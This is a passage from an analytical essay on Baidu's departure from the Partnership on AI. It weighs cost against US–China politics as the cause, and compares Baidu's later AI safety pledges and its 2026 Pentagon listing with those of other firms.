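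PAI gave no reasons for any of these departures in its reports. But more than a quarter of the other corporate partners left within about a year, including PayPal, whose exit can be explained without the US–China dispute. Baidu's exit looks much less unusual alongside these others. The comparison supports a slightly different cost explanation from the one Lyons passed on: Baidu could afford the contribution but may no longer have thought it worth paying.

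The lists also make it less likely that PAI was distancing itself from China. By February 2021 PAI had gained the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a joint venture between an American think-tank and a university in Beijing.

On the public evidence, Baidu most likely made an ordinary decision not to renew its membership in a bad year. A named source gave the financial reason, Baidu's accounts show real cuts, and other companies left at about the same time. The political explanation has a plausible motive and the timing fits, but no one identified as having taken part in the decision has confirmed it. Both causes could have contributed. A budget cut might explain why Baidu was looking for memberships to drop, and bad relations between China and the United States might explain why it dropped this one.

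Private documents could settle whether Baidu left over cost or politics. The most useful would be its correspondence with PAI about renewal, which should show when the payment fell due, what reason Baidu gave and whether PAI offered easier terms. The contributors' names missing from PAI's public tax returns would show whether Baidu paid for 2020 and how much it had paid before. Baidu's records of the memberships it dropped and kept that year would be a good test of motive. Cancelling Chinese and American memberships alike would point to cost, while keeping expensive Chinese ones and dropping cheaper American ones would make politics much more likely. Minutes of PAI's board from the first half of 2020 might show whether any American partner had objected to Baidu. A message from a Chinese ministry telling Baidu to leave would almost certainly establish a political motive.

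## Whether the exit closed a channel between the two industries

Even if Baidu left PAI for ordinary reasons, its exit could have done harm. Without its only company from mainland China, PAI had no Chinese developer to tell the other members how an idea would work in China, or to argue against it. Singer (2025) makes a similar point in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saying that a later set of safety pledges would be of limited use without companies from one of the two leading countries in advanced AI. Even rare contact can be valuable. If a fault in a Chinese self-driving system had worried American engineers in 2021, it would have helped them to know whom to ask at Baidu.

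The other view is that the two industries lost little, because contact moved elsewhere or because PAI had never provided much of it. Baidu made no visible contribution, which supports this view, but it was a member for less than two years and might have done more had it stayed. Events after 2020 are a better test.

### PAI without Baidu

Baidu had told PAI that it hoped to return in 2021. PAI's notice that it was not taking new enquiries until early that year might have delayed a newcomer, but probably not a former partner already discussing renewal. Baidu is missing from the partner lists in PAI's *2024 Annual Report* and *Annual Report 2025*, and no announcement that it rejoined in between has surfaced.

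The six other companies that left PAI at about the same time are also missing from both lists. So normally a company that left did not return, and Baidu's absence needs no special explanation.

No other company from mainland China replaced Baidu, although PAI grew to more than 140 partners in 17 countries. At least four partners on the 2025 list are based or have an office in mainland China or Hong Kong: the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center, Digital Asia Hub, HKUST's AI research centre and Concordia AI. None is a commercial AI developer.

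Concordia AI joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2025 as one of ten new partners. In PAI's announcement, it describes itself as a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that researches AI safety, advises leading AI companies and policymakers, and promotes international dialogue. Its founder, Brian Tse, said membership would increase its impact through PAI's global community.

A group like this is a different kind of member from a developer. If PAI recommended a new safety test, Baidu could run it on its own products and report what went wrong. Concordia AI has no such products. It can explain the test to the companies it advises and tell PAI why they might resist it, but the companies decide whether to use it. But talking about safety across borders is Concordia AI's main work, while Baidu had a business to run and trade secrets to protect. Concordia AI can also take an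 idea to several companies. It may well be a better source of information than Baidu was. It has less power to change what a Chinese company builds, though there is no sign that PAI ever changed what Baidu built.

A company could also work with PAI without being a partner. Salesforce was one of the six that left, but the 2025 report quotes Salesforce's ethics chief on the value of working in PAI's steering committee on business uses of AI.

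TikTok is a more relevant case. It is on neither partner list, but its *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* describes it as a launch supporter of PAI's framework on synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance still owned TikTok in May 2024, when the two companies sued to overturn an American law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it.

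PAI required the framework's supporters to write case studies. TikTok's case study, *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* (Partnership on AI), describes a switch that creators use to label AI-generated posts, and the difficulty of deciding which posts need a label. TikTok credits the framework with showing it how people could misuse synthetic media, and says it responded to PAI's recommendations on disclosure. This is a company's account of its own good conduct, so it deserves some scepticism. Still, TikTok left a fuller public record of its work with PAI as an outsider than Baidu did as a member. But TikTok doesn't operate in mainland China, where ByteDance runs a separate app, so its experience may have taught PAI little about how Chinese companies use AI at home.

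### Huawei, Lenovo and technical standards

American and Chinese companies have also joined a different kind of organisation, the Agentic AI Foundation, which develops open standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It is part of the Linux Foundation, a US nonprofit that supports open-source software. The Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)*.

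On 24 February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members. Huawei and Lenovo were among the 18 that joined at the second, "Gold" level. The US government had put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, so even a company under American export restrictions could join. Alibaba joined in August, when membership reached 247 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). Baidu does not appear in any of these three announcements, but they do not cover every member.

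Technical standards are easier to share than ethical commitments. One of the foundation's projects is MCP, a protocol for connecting AI agents to other software. If a company's agents don't follow the protocol, they won't work with tools that depend on it, and customers will notice. The company therefore has a commercial reason to comply, and anyone can test whether it has, neither of which was true of PAI's tenets.

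Huawei and Google can also share a protocol without agreeing about surveillance. Bill Ren Xudong, who handles Huawei's relations with open-source groups, explained the company's decision to join in terms of innovation "for the shared benefit of all". Baidu had made a similar choice when it joined the Open Invention Network.

The foundation is good evidence that the two industries can still do technical work together, but weak evidence that their discussion of ethics moved there. MCP doesn't govern what an agent is used for, so an agent could follow it perfectly while helping police track a minority.

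### Baidu's later safety commitments

In December 2024, Baidu made new promises about AI safety by signing a Chinese pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). It was one of the first 17 companies to sign, along with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and others. It had not signed the international pledges that companies made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) lists sixteen original signatories, and Zhipu AI is the only Chinese company among them. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), but Baidu did not. Kai-Fu Lee, who had complained in 2018 that PAI had no Chinese members, founded 01.ai.

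Both sets of pledges are more specific than the tenets Baidu endorsed in 2018. They use the term "red-teaming" for tests in which experts try to make a system fail or misbehave.

| | PAI tenets | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Ensure that AI is robust; no method specified | Red-teaming by insiders and outsiders | Red-teaming before a model's release or update |
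| When to stop | No provision | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot stay below set thresholds | Set "realistic" risk baselines; no promise to stop |
| Disclosure | Open research and dialogue | Publish a safety framework for severe risks | Explain a model's capabilities, limits and risks |
| Responsibility inside the company | No provision | Assign roles and resources | Appoint a leader and a specialised team |
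| Human rights | Oppose AI that would violate them | No mention | No mention, but covers privacy and discrimination |

An outsider could check whether Baidu has kept some of the Chinese commitments, such as publishing a model's limitations. But they include neither the tenets' promise on human rights nor Seoul's promise to stop. Singer suggests that red lines like Seoul's may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

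None of these documents includes penalties, but the Chinese one may have more force in practice. Singer points out that the think-tank behind it belongs to China's industry ministry, and that earlier recommendations from the same industry alliance became a basis for regulating recommendation algorithms and deepfakes there. A Chinese company that signs may therefore expect the promise to become law. PAI had no such connection to a regulator.

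Baidu probably did not sign because of what it had learnt in PAI, since sixteen other Chinese companies signed the same text and none of them seems to have belonged to PAI. The Seoul commitments are a more likely influence. Singer found similar commitments and sometimes identical wording in the two documents, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also says that the Chinese text closely mirrors the Seoul one. This is the best evidence that the two industries lost little when Baidu left PAI, because Baidu and its competitors got ideas about safety from a public document that most of them had not signed.

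However, copying a document is a limited form of contact. A Chinese company can learn from it that it should test its models, but not what American companies found when they tested theirs. In July 2025 the Chinese organisers published a revised framework with a new pledge to exchange experience of identifying and preventing risks. They also planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reproduces the full text of the framework, which does not list the signatories, so it is unclear whether Baidu has accepted the new pledge.

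Baidu was absent from Seoul, but it may have had an opportunity to take part. The organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, according to Singer, who does not say which ones. Signing might not have changed much, either. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, but also IBM and Samsung.

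### The Pentagon's listing of Baidu

Baidu would find it harder to join an American forum now than in 2020. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon added Baidu, Alibaba and others to its list of companies that aid China's military, then withdrew the new version within minutes without explanation, as Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported. On 8 June it published an updated list that again included Baidu, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Baidu had left PAI six years earlier, so the listing cannot explain why it left or why it did not return in the years between.

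The law lets the Pentagon list a company it considers "affiliated" with certain Chinese military or government bodies, or a contributor to China's defence industry, even if the Chinese army neither owns nor controls it. Baidu told the state-run Global Times that it "categorically" rejected its inclusion on the list and that there was no credible justification for it (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026).

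No lawsuit by Baidu or removal from the list has come to light, so the designation appears to stand. Other companies have had some success in court. On 7 August 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company it had listed on the same day as Baidu. The court found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The ruling suggests that a listing alone doesn't prove military ties, but it doesn't show whether the Pentagon has a better case against Baidu.

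The restrictions that WilmerHale describes mainly concern what the Pentagon buys, and none of them bars an American nonprofit from admitting Baidu. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign contracts with listed companies, and a ban on buying many of their goods and services through other suppliers takes effect a year later. A nonprofit without defence contracts could apparently still accept an annual contribution from Baidu.

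Its other members might object, though. Since 30 June the Pentagon has also been unable to contract with companies whose lobbyists act for a listed company (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and lobbyists dropped Chinese clients as a result, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon and Microsoft both sell to the Pentagon, so their lawyers would probably want to examine any arrangement that included Baidu, even though sitting in a forum with Baidu is not the same as sharing a lobbyist with it and PAI's founders said they did not intend to lobby. The judge in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) compared a listing to "a scarlet letter" and wrote that Congress had created the list partly to warn others away.

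Alibaba joined the Agentic AI Foundation two months after the Pentagon listed it, so a listing need not rule out membership of every American body. By then, though, Alibaba had sued and won temporary relief from the lobbying restriction. The foundation's members also had a reason to want Alibaba, since a standard is more useful when more companies adopt it. PAI would have less to gain from readmitting Baidu, and would have to explain why a group whose members promise to oppose abuses of AI had admitted a company that the US government links to China's military.
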